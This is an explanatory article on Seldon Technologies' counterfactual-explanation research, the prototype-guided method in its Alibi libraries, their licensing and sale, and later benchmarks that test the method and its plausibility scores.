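# Seldon Technologies' research on counterfactual explanations and the monitoring of deployed models

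## Seldon, the Alibi libraries and the ideas behind the papers

Seldon Technologies was a London company that made software for running machine learning models in production, where a business such as a bank or retailer acts on their predictions. Its researchers wrote two papers on what happens after a model goes live. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) described a fast way to find changes to an input that would have changed a model's prediction. In *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020), Klaise, Van Looveren, Clive Cox, Giovanni Vacanti and Alexandru Coca set out how a company can monitor a live model for problems and explain its predictions on request.

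Seldon's research grew out of its business. Alex Housley founded the company in 2014 after running a news recommendation start-up, where, according to the Alan Turing Institute, he found it hard to deploy models at scale. Seldon's main product, Seldon Core, runs a customer's trained model on the customer's servers. A good score on test data does not guarantee good predictions after launch, as Klaise and colleagues point out, and the true answers needed to check a live model often come late or never. Many models are also too complicated for even their builders to understand. Seldon had a commercial reason to work on these problems. In *Release 0.4.1 Hightlights*, the notes to an early version of Seldon Core, it offered customers a model together with an explainer from Alibi, its own library.

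### Counterfactual explanations and the nearest change

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. This is more useful to the applicant than a full description of the model, which may contain millions of numbers. They were writing about European data protection law, which they read as containing no binding right to an explanation. They proposed that organisations should give counterfactuals anyway, since these help a person understand or contest a decision, or get a better one next time, while the workings of the model stay private.

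They also showed how to compute one. Let $x$ be the applicant's data, $f$ the model, $y'$ the prediction the applicant wants and $x'$ the altered data. The program looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is the squared gap between the prediction on the altered data, $x'$, and the prediction the applicant wants, $y'$. The second, $d$, is the distance between the altered data and the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The program adjusts $x'$ to make the sum small, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. The search can end at a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations.

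Much depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot anyway. Summing absolute differences, where the more familiar Euclidean distance squares them, also tends to leave most features alone. This property is called sparsity, and it is what lets the explanation fit into a sentence.

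The effect shows in a small experiment with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT). Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring each of five students to the average prediction. With plain squared distances the program gave race, which the data record only as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 just moved the nonsense somewhere else: a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 now needed 8.4, and another student's fell to −1.6, when American averages normally run from 0 to about 4. With the recommended distance the first student kept the 2.7 and needed an exam score of 34.9 in place of 18.3, which at least could happen. (The experiment turned up something else. For both Black students the counterfactual included becoming white, which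 is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race alone, however, is no evidence that race played no part.)

Even with better scaling, the formula measures only how far $x'$ lies from the original, not whether such an $x'$ could exist. This problem is especially clear with images. Researchers had already found that a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can make an image classifier switch to an entirely different class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that finding such a change is the same search as finding a counterfactual. They suggested that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and warned that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the original. In their view, counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain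 decisions about images.

Van Looveren and Klaise start from this weakness and illustrate it with house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and the owner wants to know what would raise the valuation above that. Adding bedrooms alone is enough. This counterfactual does very well by the formula because it flips the prediction by changing only one feature. But the floor area is still that of a cheaper house, so the counterfactual lacks plausibility, meaning that it does not resemble real examples of its new class, the houses in the training data worth more than £500,000.

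Wachter and colleagues knew that their method lets each feature change independently of the others, and they defended the choice. A causal model linking features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is very hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person. Someone checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one either, because a single entry can be wrong on its own. This is a good defence for that use, but it helps much less with the house owner, who wants to know what to build.

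### Black boxes, autoencoders, outliers and drift

A program can query a black-box model for predictions but cannot look inside it. Klaise and colleagues contrast this with white-box access, where a method can also read internals such as gradients, which give the change in the prediction for a small change in each input. Black-box access is natural for a live model, but it slows the search for a counterfactual. The program has to estimate the gradients by changing each feature slightly, one at a time, so the number of queries grows with the number of features. Wachter and colleagues use "black box" in their title in a slightly different sense. The person who gets the explanation never has to see inside the model, though the program that computes it may well use gradients.

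An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that list. One trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well but would rebuild a photograph of a face poorly. The size of the error is therefore a rough measure of how much an input differs from the training data. Seldon's researchers used this error to keep counterfactuals realistic and to detect unusual inputs to deployed models.

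Those strange inputs are outliers, inputs that are individually unlike the training data, such as a loan application with three extra zeros typed into the income. A model will usually still return a prediction for an outlier, and may do so with high confidence. Drift is harder to see because each input may look normal on its own. If wages rise for several years, each application remains ordinary, but the applicants as a group no longer resemble those in the training data. A drift detector therefore tests whether a sample of the training data and a sample of recent requests could have come from the same distribution.

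### The Alibi libraries

Seldon put its methods into free Python libraries. The earliest release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi* (2024) is version 0.1.0, from 3 May 2019. It included anchor explanations, which find a few features that are enough to keep a prediction the same whatever the values of the other features. Version 0.2.0 added the prototype method three weeks later, before the paper about it came out.

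In October 2019 Seldon created a separate repository for a second library, Alibi Detect, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. This library detects outliers, drift and adversarial inputs. The original library continued to focus on explanations and came to be called Alibi Explain, although programmers still install it as "alibi". By June 2020, when Seldon announced version 0.5.0 with three more methods, the explanation work had won an innovation award from CogX.

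*Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), a short article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, gives the fullest account of the first library. The library covers eight methods because people need explanations for different purposes, such as a data scientist's debugging or a regulator's audit, and because a single method can mislead. Two of the methods produce counterfactuals, one based on the work of Wachter and colleagues and the other the prototype method. Both work only on classification models with tabular or image inputs, and only the prototype method can handle categorical features such as a person's occupation. The library returns each explanation with a record of the settings used, so that someone can later check how it was produced.

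The article also compares Alibi Explain with four other libraries and gives it a tick in all seven columns. The authors chose the columns, and one of them, "deployment options", covers Seldon's own line of business. Still, the library did connect to Seldon Core and to KFServing, another system for serving models, and the authors presented this link to deployment as what set it apart.

### Licence, sale and maintenance

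Until January 2024 anyone could use both libraries for any purpose under Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence. On 22 January Seldon (2024) announced that all future releases of Alibi Explain, Alibi Detect and Seldon Core would use the Business Source License 1.1. Seldon said that the projects had become worth more than their licensing and pricing brought in, and that it wanted to reduce the threat of others profiting from its work.

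Under the new terms, the source code stays public and use outside production is free. Production use requires a commercial licence. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* define production broadly, as any model outside a pre-production environment such as development, testing or staging. Non-profit educational institutions may use the libraries in production for free, as long as they do not sell them or build them into something they sell. Seldon used to call the libraries open source and now calls them "source-available".

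The restriction on each version ends four years after its release, when the version moves to the Apache 2.0 licence. The first releases under the restrictive licence were Alibi Explain 0.9.5 and Alibi Detect 0.11.5, both on 22 January 2024, so they become open source in January 2028.

Earlier versions stay under Apache 2.0, because Seldon's announcement covers only future releases and the Apache licence grants its rights irrevocably. The FAQ page has only placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum") under the question about earlier versions. A company that wants to use the prototype method in a live system without paying can use Alibi Explain 0.9.4, from July 2023, without the later fixes.

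SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported on 25 June that TrueFoundry, a San Francisco company that sells software for running and governing AI systems, had bought Seldon Technologies Ltd. for an undisclosed price. Seldon had by then raised about $33 million, and its customers included PayPal, Audi and Experian. TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj (2026), described the deal more narrowly in *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, writing that TrueFoundry had acquired "Seldon's business and customers". The two descriptions may well refer to the same transaction, but buying a business is legally different from buying the company that owns it, and the difference could affect who holds the rights to the Alibi code.

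Bajaj does not mention the libraries. In a technical post on 24 June about joining the two platforms, however, TrueFoundry (2026) had listed Alibi Detect and Alibi Explain among the things Seldon brings. That suggests the libraries are part of the deal, but leaves open who will maintain them and on what terms.

Maintenance had already slowed before the sale, more for one library than for the other. Alibi Detect 0.12.0 came out in April 2024. Version 0.13.0 followed on 11 December 2025, according to Seldon's *alibi-detect* page on the Python Package Index. Seldon's draft notes (2025) list support for Python 3.12 as the main change, along with repairs to two outlier detectors. The release added no new methods, but it keeps the library usable.

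The latest release of Alibi Explain is 0.9.6, from 18 April 2024, which was still at the top of Seldon's *Releases* (2024) page two years later. Nobody has formally closed the project, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the repository as late as 4 September 2025, along with 155 open issues. The release notes list official support for Python only up to version 3.11, added in June 2023, so the prototype method is not guaranteed to run on newer versions.

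## The 2019 paper: counterfactual explanations guided by class prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise circulated their paper in 2019 and published it in 2021 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. They want a counterfactual to get the intended prediction from the model (validity), change few features (sparsity) and lie close to the training data (plausibility, which they call interpretability). They also want the search for it to be fast enough for practical use.

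In the paper's house-price example, the house with extra bedrooms is fairly ordinary among all the houses in the training data and unusual only among the expensive ones. The search therefore has to compare the counterfactual with real examples of its new class, which it does using the class prototype.

### The loss, term by term

The method looks for a change $\delta$ to the original input $x_0$ that makes a sum of penalties, called the loss, as small as possible. The basic loss is

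$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

The prediction term, $L_{\text{pred}}$, pushes the input out of its original class $t_0$. If $f_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, then

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\max\Big(f_{t_0}(x_0+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t_0}f_i(x_0+\delta),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

If the model gives the original class a probability of 0.7 and the most probable other class 0.2, the term is 0.5. It falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far below zero the term can go. Van Looveren and Klaise set it to 0, so the term doesn't fall any further if the model becomes more confident in the new class. Wachter and colleagues aimed for a particular prediction, whereas here the new prediction can be any class other than the original.

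The other two terms measure distance. $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, which favours sparsity, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes, which penalises large changes heavily. The weight $c$ is hard to set because the distance terms keep the change too small to flip the prediction if $c$ is too low, and the counterfactual changes more than it needs to if $c$ is too high.

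Nothing so far keeps the counterfactual realistic. Dhurandhar and colleagues had tried to fix this in 2018 by adding the reconstruction error of an autoencoder:

$$L_{\text{AE}}=\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

This loss penalises inputs unlike the training data but ignores class. Van Looveren and Klaise show a handwritten 5 that the search turned into a "3" using this loss. The classifier labels the result a 3, but it still looks like a 5 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a clear 5, so it is close to training images of the wrong class.

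Their own addition is the prototype term:

$$L_{\text{proto}}=\theta\lVert\mathrm{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\mathrm{proto}_j\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathrm{ENC}$ is the encoder half of the autoencoder, and $\mathrm{proto}_j$ is the prototype of the nearest other class, $j$. The term pulls the compressed version of the counterfactual towards a typical member of that class. The full loss is the sum of these terms, though the autoencoder term is now optional.

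### Finding the prototype

The program first asks the model to classify a sample of the training data, so the sample needs no labels of its own. The classes are therefore those the model sees, mistakes included. With an encoder, the algorithm continues as follows:

1. Encode the original input and every example in the sample.
2. In each class, take the $K$ examples whose encodings lie nearest to that of the original, and average them. This average is the class prototype.
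3. Choose the nearest prototype that belongs to a class other than the original one.
4. Minimise the loss with that prototype in it.

Without an encoder, the program builds a k-d tree, a search structure that finds nearest neighbours quickly, for each class. It finds the $k$-th nearest example to the original in every other class and uses the closest of these as the prototype. The program measures distances between raw features, and the prototype is a real training example. This has a small advantage over using an average of encodings, because the model has already put the example in another class, so changing the input to match it is guaranteed to change the prediction.

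Both algorithms minimise the loss with FISTA, a standard optimisation method. Each step adjusts $\delta$ slightly to reduce the loss, with momentum from earlier steps, and resets to zero any feature change smaller than $\beta$. Van Looveren and Klaise then keep the step with the smallest distance penalty among those where the model predicted another class. This choice does not depend on the prototype, so it tends to select inputs that have only just crossed into the new class.

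### Dropping the prediction term

The prediction term is expensive with a black-box model, because the program has to estimate the gradient for each feature from two queries:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\approx\frac{f(x+\epsilon_k)-f(x-\epsilon_k)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is a small change, of size $\epsilon$, to feature $k$ alone. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 features, so each step requires 1,568 model calls, and a search can take thousands of steps.

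Only the prediction term needs these gradients. The prototype term also pulls the input towards another class, but its gradient comes from the encoder, or from simple arithmetic if the program uses k-d trees. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore drop the prediction term for black-box models. The program then calls the model once per step to check whether the class has changed.

The price is that validity now depends on the prototype weight $\theta$. Take an input at $(0,0)$ with its prototype at $(2,1)$, an L1 weight $\beta$ of 0.1, and a model that changes its prediction when the two features sum to more than 2. The prototype sums to 3, so it is safely in the new class. Without an encoder or a prediction term, the loss is

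$$0.1\,(|\delta_1|+|\delta_2|)+\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\theta\big[(\delta_1-2)^2+(\delta_2-1)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives each feature the value $(\theta p-0.05)/(1+\theta)$, where $p$ is the prototype's value for that feature. With $\theta=1$ the minimum is at $(0.975, 0.475)$. The features sum to 1.45 and the prediction stays the same, because the distance terms keep the input about halfway to the prototype. With $\theta=10$ the minimum is near $(1.81, 0.90)$, a sum of about 2.7, and the prediction flips. The minimum crosses the boundary only when $\theta$ exceeds 2.1. A prediction term with a large enough $c$ would have kept moving the input until the class changed, but the prototype term doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

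### Putting categories on a number line

The search changes features by small amounts, which makes no sense for a categorical feature such as occupation or level of education. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore work out how far apart the categories are and use those distances to give each one a number.

The paper offers two ways to measure the distance between categories, such as two education levels. The Modified Value Distance Metric compares the model's predictions. If the model predicts a high income for 40% of people with a bachelor's degree and 10% of those who finished only high school, the shares differ by 0.3 for each of the two classes, high and low income, so the distance is 0.6. The Association-Based Distance Metric compares the other features instead of the predictions. Two education levels are close if the people who have them tend to have similar jobs, hours and so on. This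 metric can fail when the features are unrelated, because the other features then provide no basis for comparison.

A technique called multidimensional scaling turns the distances into points on a plane, and each category's number is its distance from a reference point on that plane. The search varies this number, and the program rounds it to the nearest category before calling the model. On US census data, the association-based metric ordered education levels as a person would expect, from dropout to doctorate. An earlier method that ordered categories by frequency put dropouts between people with bachelor's and associate degrees. In one resulting counterfactual, the model would predict an income of more than $50,000 a year for a 46-year-old man with a high school education and a private-sector job if he instead had a bachelor's degree and a state government job.

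Education suits this treatment because its levels have a natural order. Occupations mostly lack one, and two very different occupations can end up with nearly the same number if they are equally far from the reference point. For categories, the paper provides only these illustrations and no measurements of how good the counterfactuals are.

### Two scores for plausibility

To measure plausibility, Van Looveren and Klaise trained a separate autoencoder on each class, alongside one trained on all classes. Their first score, IM1, compares how well two of them reconstruct the counterfactual $x_{\text{cf}}$:

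$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}-\mathrm{AE}_i(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}-\mathrm{AE}_{t_0}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

$\mathrm{AE}_i$ was trained only on the new class and $\mathrm{AE}_{t_0}$ only on the original one. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its original one.

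The second score, IM2, compares two reconstructions with each other:

$$\mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_i(x_{\text{cf}})-\mathrm{AE}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

$\mathrm{AE}$ is the autoencoder trained on all classes. Given a 5 altered to pass as a 3, it tends to reconstruct the 5, while the autoencoder trained only on 3s cannot, so their outputs differ and IM2 rises. Lower values are meant to be better for both IM1 and IM2. The unconvincing 3 scored 1.81 on IM1 and 0.15 on IM2. A 6 that the method made from another 5, this time with the prototype term, scored 1.04 and 0.12.

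### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a neural network that classified 98.6% of the test images correctly. Van Looveren and Klaise took 50 test images of each digit and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each version of the loss. Each prototype was the average of the five nearest encodings. The program had access to the network's gradients and ran on a laptop.

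| Terms in the loss | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | IM2 (×10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, distance (the basic loss) | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Prediction, distance, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Prediction, distance, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Prediction, distance, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Distance, prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
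| Distance, autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The prototype term made the search much faster and improved both scores by more than the autoencoder term did. The version with only distance and prototype terms was the fastest and had the best IM1. But its IM1 still averaged 1.10, so by the paper's measure the typical counterfactual looked slightly more like its old class than its new one.

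Both scores were worse when the autoencoder term was added to a loss with a prototype, but Van Looveren and Klaise also halved the prototype weight in those versions, from 200 to 100, so either change could be responsible. They also say that with the basic loss, most of the time was spent looking for a workable $c$. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which gives $c$ as fixed at 1 throughout, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from avoiding a search for $c$.

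The paper also times the method with black-box access to the model, using one test image per digit. The basic loss took 54.64 seconds for 100 steps, while the version with only distance and prototype terms took 0.53 seconds, about a hundred times less. If the basic loss needed as many steps as in the main experiment, a single explanation would take about 47 minutes. This speedup is the paper's strongest practical result, because a company can hardly keep a customer waiting that long.

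Van Looveren and Klaise also checked plausibility without autoencoders. For each digit, they used a statistical test to find which loss gave counterfactuals most like real test images and which losses were clearly worse. Where they had more than 200 counterfactuals to compare, the two losses without a prototype accounted for most of the clearly worse results. They tested each digit separately because pooling the digits favored the basic loss, whose counterfactuals had barely changed from the real images they started as.

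### Results on breast cancer data

The second experiment used 569 records of cell nuclei, each labelled malignant or benign and described by 30 numbers. The numbers are the mean, error and worst value of ten attributes, such as radius and texture. The classifier was trained on the first 550 records, and the last 19 were test cases, each run with five random seeds. The prototypes were found using k-d trees.

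With the basic loss, the search took 2.68 seconds and the counterfactuals scored 2.07 on IM1. Adding the prototype term reduced these figures to 0.35 seconds and 0.94, and also removing the prediction term reduced them to 0.22 seconds and 0.88. Here the counterfactuals looked more like their new class on average. But 19 cases is a very small test, and the two class autoencoders used to compute the scores were trained on only 550 records in total.

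Using prototypes made the counterfactuals less sparse in both experiments. The basic loss made the smallest changes, as expected, because Van Looveren and Klaise measured sparsity with the same distance terms that this loss minimises. On the cancer data they also counted the features that moved by more than one standard deviation. The prototype versions changed more features, but more of these belonged to the same attribute. If the worst radius in a sample goes up, the mean radius should usually go up too, so some of the extra changes make the counterfactual believable, though they also make the explanation longer.

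Varying the prototype weight from 10 to 200 made little difference on this dataset. This is only partly reassuring, because the loss in this check still included the prediction term, and validity depends most on the weight when that term is removed. Neither of the main results tables gives the share of searches that succeeded.

The experiments show that the prototype term improves this loss on two small datasets. The main comparisons are all between versions of the same loss, and the basic version only resembles the method of Wachter and colleagues. Van Looveren and Klaise cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues that measured how accurately and quickly people did a task with the help of examples, but they did not run a similar test or ask people whether the counterfactuals helped.

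### CounterfactualProto in Alibi Explain

Seldon's *Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes*, the documentation for the May 2019 release, already includes the prototype term and refers to "a forthcoming paper" for more details. That version averaged every example of a class. In July 2019 Seldon added the option to use only the nearest $k$ examples, and in September it added support for categories, according to its release notes (Seldon, 2024).

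The library goes beyond the paper by letting a user choose the target class. The nearest class to a handwritten 9 is usually 4, but Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST* has an example that steers a 9 towards a 7. The library also adjusts $c$ automatically, as Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto* shows. By default, it starts with $c$ at 10 and runs ten rounds, lowering $c$ after a success to get a smaller change and raising it after a failure.

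Seldon's *CFProto* also adds a threshold on the trust score, which it defines as the counterfactual's distance from the prototype of its old class divided by its distance from the prototype of its new one. With a threshold of 1, the program rejects any counterfactual that is closer to the old class. This helps against inputs that have only just crossed the boundary, but the default threshold of 0 turns the check off.

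Other defaults matter more. According to Seldon's reference page for *alibi.explainers.cfproto*, the prototype weight $\theta$ is also 0 by default, so a user who supplies an encoder but doesn't set the weight gets counterfactuals with no guidance from the prototype. With an encoder, $k$ defaults to every example in the class, although Van Looveren and Klaise had found on MNIST that averaging the whole class made counterfactuals less plausible than averaging a moderate number of neighbours.

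To drop the prediction term, the user sets the starting value of $c$ to 0 and allows one round. The program then cannot compensate if $\theta$ is too low. In a case like the one above with a weight of 1, it would return no counterfactual and log the warning "No counterfactual found!"

A plausible counterfactual can still be useless as advice. To lift a district's house prices above the median, the counterfactual in Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on California housing dataset* cuts the average household from 2.68 people to 1.77 and moves the district about a third of a degree south. Van Looveren and Klaise wrote that fixing selected features would give people steps they could take. However, Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the inability to restrict which features change as a known issue with CounterfactualProto, and suggests that users who need such restrictions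 try a newer method in the library based on reinforcement learning.

Seldon also warns that CounterfactualProto does not work with decision trees or random forests. Their predictions stay constant over whole regions and then jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Seldon's *Algorithm Overview* lists the method as black-box with an asterisk, meaning that it assumes a differentiable model, so the paper's description of it as "model agnostic" needs qualifying. The problem comes from the prediction term. A search guided by the prototype alone never uses the model's gradient, so in principle it could work on a tree.

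Most of these problems are hard to fix because the code relies on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Since August 2020 it has run on TensorFlow 2 only in a compatibility mode, which users have to switch on and which prevents some of Alibi Explain's newer methods from running in the same session. Seldon said at the time that a rewrite was under way, but the FAQ page now describes it as "currently not prioritised", and the option to hold features fixed depends on that rewrite. A release in January 2022 stopped the method working with categorical data until March, and in May Seldon fixed a bug in the scaling step that assigns numbers to categories. Results on categorical data from earlier versions may therefore differ from what the current code produces.

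## How the prototype method fared in other researchers' tests

The 2019 experiments mainly compared the prototype method with other versions of its own loss, so they could not show how it performs against rival methods. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *CEL*, using a benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets with shared data splits, classifiers and measures. The prototype method, which they call CEGP, changed few features but was very slow.

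### Speed in two recent benchmarks

In their main comparison, Furman and colleagues tested seven methods that explain one prediction at a time. On seven classification datasets, CEGP took 474.4 seconds on average. The fastest of the seven methods, CCHVAE, which uses a type of autoencoder to keep its counterfactuals realistic, took 11.70 seconds. Furman and colleagues call CEGP "impractical for large-scale applications". They also report a time of under a second for the method of Wachter and colleagues, which was not among the seven.

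This doesn't contradict the hundredfold speed-up that Van Looveren and Klaise reported, because a method can become a hundred times faster than it was and still be slower than a different method.

The paper's main text does not say whether the 474.4 seconds is for one input or a whole test set, but it is very probably for a whole test set. One of the datasets, HELOC, has 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, and the benchmark generates explanations for roughly half of them. At eight minutes each, these would take about a month per classifier. If the time covers a test set of a thousand inputs, each explanation takes about half a second, which is fast enough for a customer who is waiting.

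*HyConEx* (2025) reports much longer times for CEGP. HyConEx is a neural network for tabular data that gives a prediction together with a counterfactual for every other class. The paper compares it with CEGP and other methods on ten datasets, and CEGP was the slowest on all ten. CEGP took 544 seconds on a small set of wine measurements and 67,349 seconds, almost 19 hours, on US census data. HyConEx took 0.05 seconds on the census data, excluding training time. However, it can explain only its own predictions, so a company with a model already in use would have to replace that model to benefit.

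The *HyConEx* tests include five of the seven datasets behind CEL's average. CEGP averaged about 24,600 seconds on those five, some fifty times its average in CEL. The two papers differ even more on its speed relative to the method of Wachter and colleagues. CEGP took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as that method in *HyConEx*, but hundreds of times as long in CEL. Both papers test the same two algorithms, so much of the difference probably comes from the code and settings.

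CEL contains both existing implementations and rewrites, and the main text does not say which kind CEGP is or what weights it used. The documentation does not clarify this, and it misdescribes the method. *Local Methods*, a page of CEL's online guide, calls CEGP a "genetic programming approach", while PyPI's *CEL* page calls it "Counterfactual with Gaussian Processes". The paper cites Van Looveren and Klaise for CEGP, and their method uses neither technique.

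The prototype method may have been slow because CEL's classifiers run in PyTorch, while Alibi's code for the method relies on TensorFlow. If Furman and colleagues used Alibi's code, it could get predictions from their classifiers but not gradients. The benchmark may then have timed the slow black-box search, since the fast one runs only if the user deliberately drops the prediction term.

### Small changes and low plausibility

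CEL measures sparsity as the share of features that a counterfactual changes. Only DiCE, which is designed to offer several different counterfactuals for one input, did better than CEGP on this measure. In 2019, the prototype term had made counterfactuals less sparse than those produced by the basic loss. The two results are compatible because every version of the loss resets small feature changes to zero, which many rival methods don't do.

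CEGP also made small changes in the 2025 tests, with the smallest Euclidean distance from the original input on six of the seven datasets without categorical features. But its counterfactuals often lacked the plausibility that the prototype term was meant to provide. The paper counts a counterfactual as plausible if it is estimated to be more typical of the new class than the median training example. None of CEGP's counterfactuals met this standard on three of the seven datasets, and 46% did on its best dataset. For HyConEx, the share was between 60% and 100%.

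This is a demanding test, since by definition about half of the real training examples would fail it. It also favours HyConEx, whose training loss penalises counterfactuals that fall below a density threshold. But these facts probably don't fully explain a score of zero for a method that pulls inputs towards typical members of the new class. Either the pull was too weak or the search stopped as soon as the prediction changed, before the input had moved far into the class. The method's preference for the smallest successful change would make it stop early in this way.

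CEGP did worst on the census data, where it found counterfactuals for only 43% of the people. Those counterfactuals never changed a categorical feature such as occupation or education. The census example in the 2019 paper changes both, so the 2025 tests probably did not use the method's scheme for putting categories on a number line. If so, the low success rate is weak evidence of how well the scheme works.

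### Asking a second classifier

In an earlier test on images, *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) examined what the common scores for counterfactuals measure. They chose three methods they expected to differ in quality: the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method, and their own generative method, which produces larger but more realistic changes.

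They also proposed a new check, in which they trained a second classifier, called the oracle, and counted how often it agreed with the first about the counterfactual's class. A change that exploits a quirk of one neural network should have little effect on another, but if a 5 has really become a 3, both networks should classify it as a 3. The count excluded counterfactuals that had failed to change the first classifier's prediction.

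| Images | Method | Size of change | IM1 | IM2 (×100) | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gradient | 16.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 73.38% |
| Digits | Prototype | 42.76 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 37.71% |
| Digits | Generative | 99.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 93.13% |
| Faces | Gradient | 147.04 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 82.82% |
| Faces | Prototype | 344.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 32.84% |
| Faces | Generative | 684.26 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 89.91% |

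The digits are from MNIST, and the classifier has the same architecture as the one in the 2019 paper. The faces are from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to switch the classifier's prediction between makeup and no makeup. The second classifier gave the original answer for two thirds of the prototype method's counterfactuals. The prototype method also failed to change the first classifier's prediction for 19% of the faces, compared with 4% for the gradient method and under 1% for the generative one.

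Surprisingly, the prototype method did much worse than the plain gradient method, which has nothing to keep its counterfactuals realistic. This may be partly because the searches stop in different places. The gradient method has a target prediction, which can lie well inside the new class, while the prototype method's counterfactuals tend to lie right next to the boundary, where two classifiers can easily disagree.

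Hvilshøj and colleagues also used FakeMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with random labels, in which the label depends only on ten pixels in the top left corner. A good counterfactual therefore changes those pixels and leaves the digit alone. The generative method did this, while the gradient and prototype methods also altered the digit. The second classifier agreed with 55.51% of the prototype method's counterfactuals and 88.31% of the gradient method's.

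The settings cast doubt on all of these results for the prototype method. Hvilshøj and colleagues state that they ran Alibi 0.5.9 with default parameters. In a later version, the prototype and autoencoder terms both have a default weight of zero. If version 0.5.9 had the same defaults and nobody changed them, the test used the basic loss without either term. However, they trained autoencoders for the method, so they may have changed the weights without reporting it. For comparison, Seldon set both weights to 100 in an early example on MNIST.

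The comparison with the generative method has a different weakness. That method works only with classifiers that can also generate images, so it explained a different model than the other two methods did. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the results, and say that they aimed to test the scores, not to find the best method.

### How IM1 and IM2 can mislead

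On the digits, IM1 and IM2, for which lower values are meant to be better, both correctly ranked the generative method best. They did not separate the other two methods, although the second classifier agreed with one of them about twice as often as with the other. On the faces, the scores barely differed between the three methods. They were slightly lower for the gradient method, whose changes were the smallest and looked less realistic to a human viewer than the generative method's.

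Tiny changes are a problem because IM1 measures reconstruction error over the whole image. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces the original image perfectly and ignores the change. If the change is 0.1 in each of 20 pixels, ignoring it adds only 0.2 to the squared error. For the score to be bad, the autoencoder for the new class has to reconstruct the rest of the image poorly, and the rest has hardly changed. This may happen with an image of a 5 and an autoencoder trained only on 3s. It is much less likely with faces, because an autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can probably reconstruct a face without it well. Both errors are then similar, and IM1 is close to 1 whatever the method has done.

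IM1 also depends on which class the counterfactual ends up in. Hvilshøj and colleagues show an image of a 1 that one search turned into a 7 and another into a 0. The two results look about equally realistic, but the 7 gets a score twice as good. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest this is because a 0 has more white pixels, which leaves more room for error. They recommend IM1 only for comparing averages, because such differences may average out over many images.

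IM2 can give dark images misleadingly good scores. It compares the reconstructions from two autoencoders, and these differ very little when the image is almost entirely black. Hvilshøj and colleagues found a nearly black image with a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, and showed that the score generally improves as the pixels get darker, so a method could improve its score by erasing the digit.

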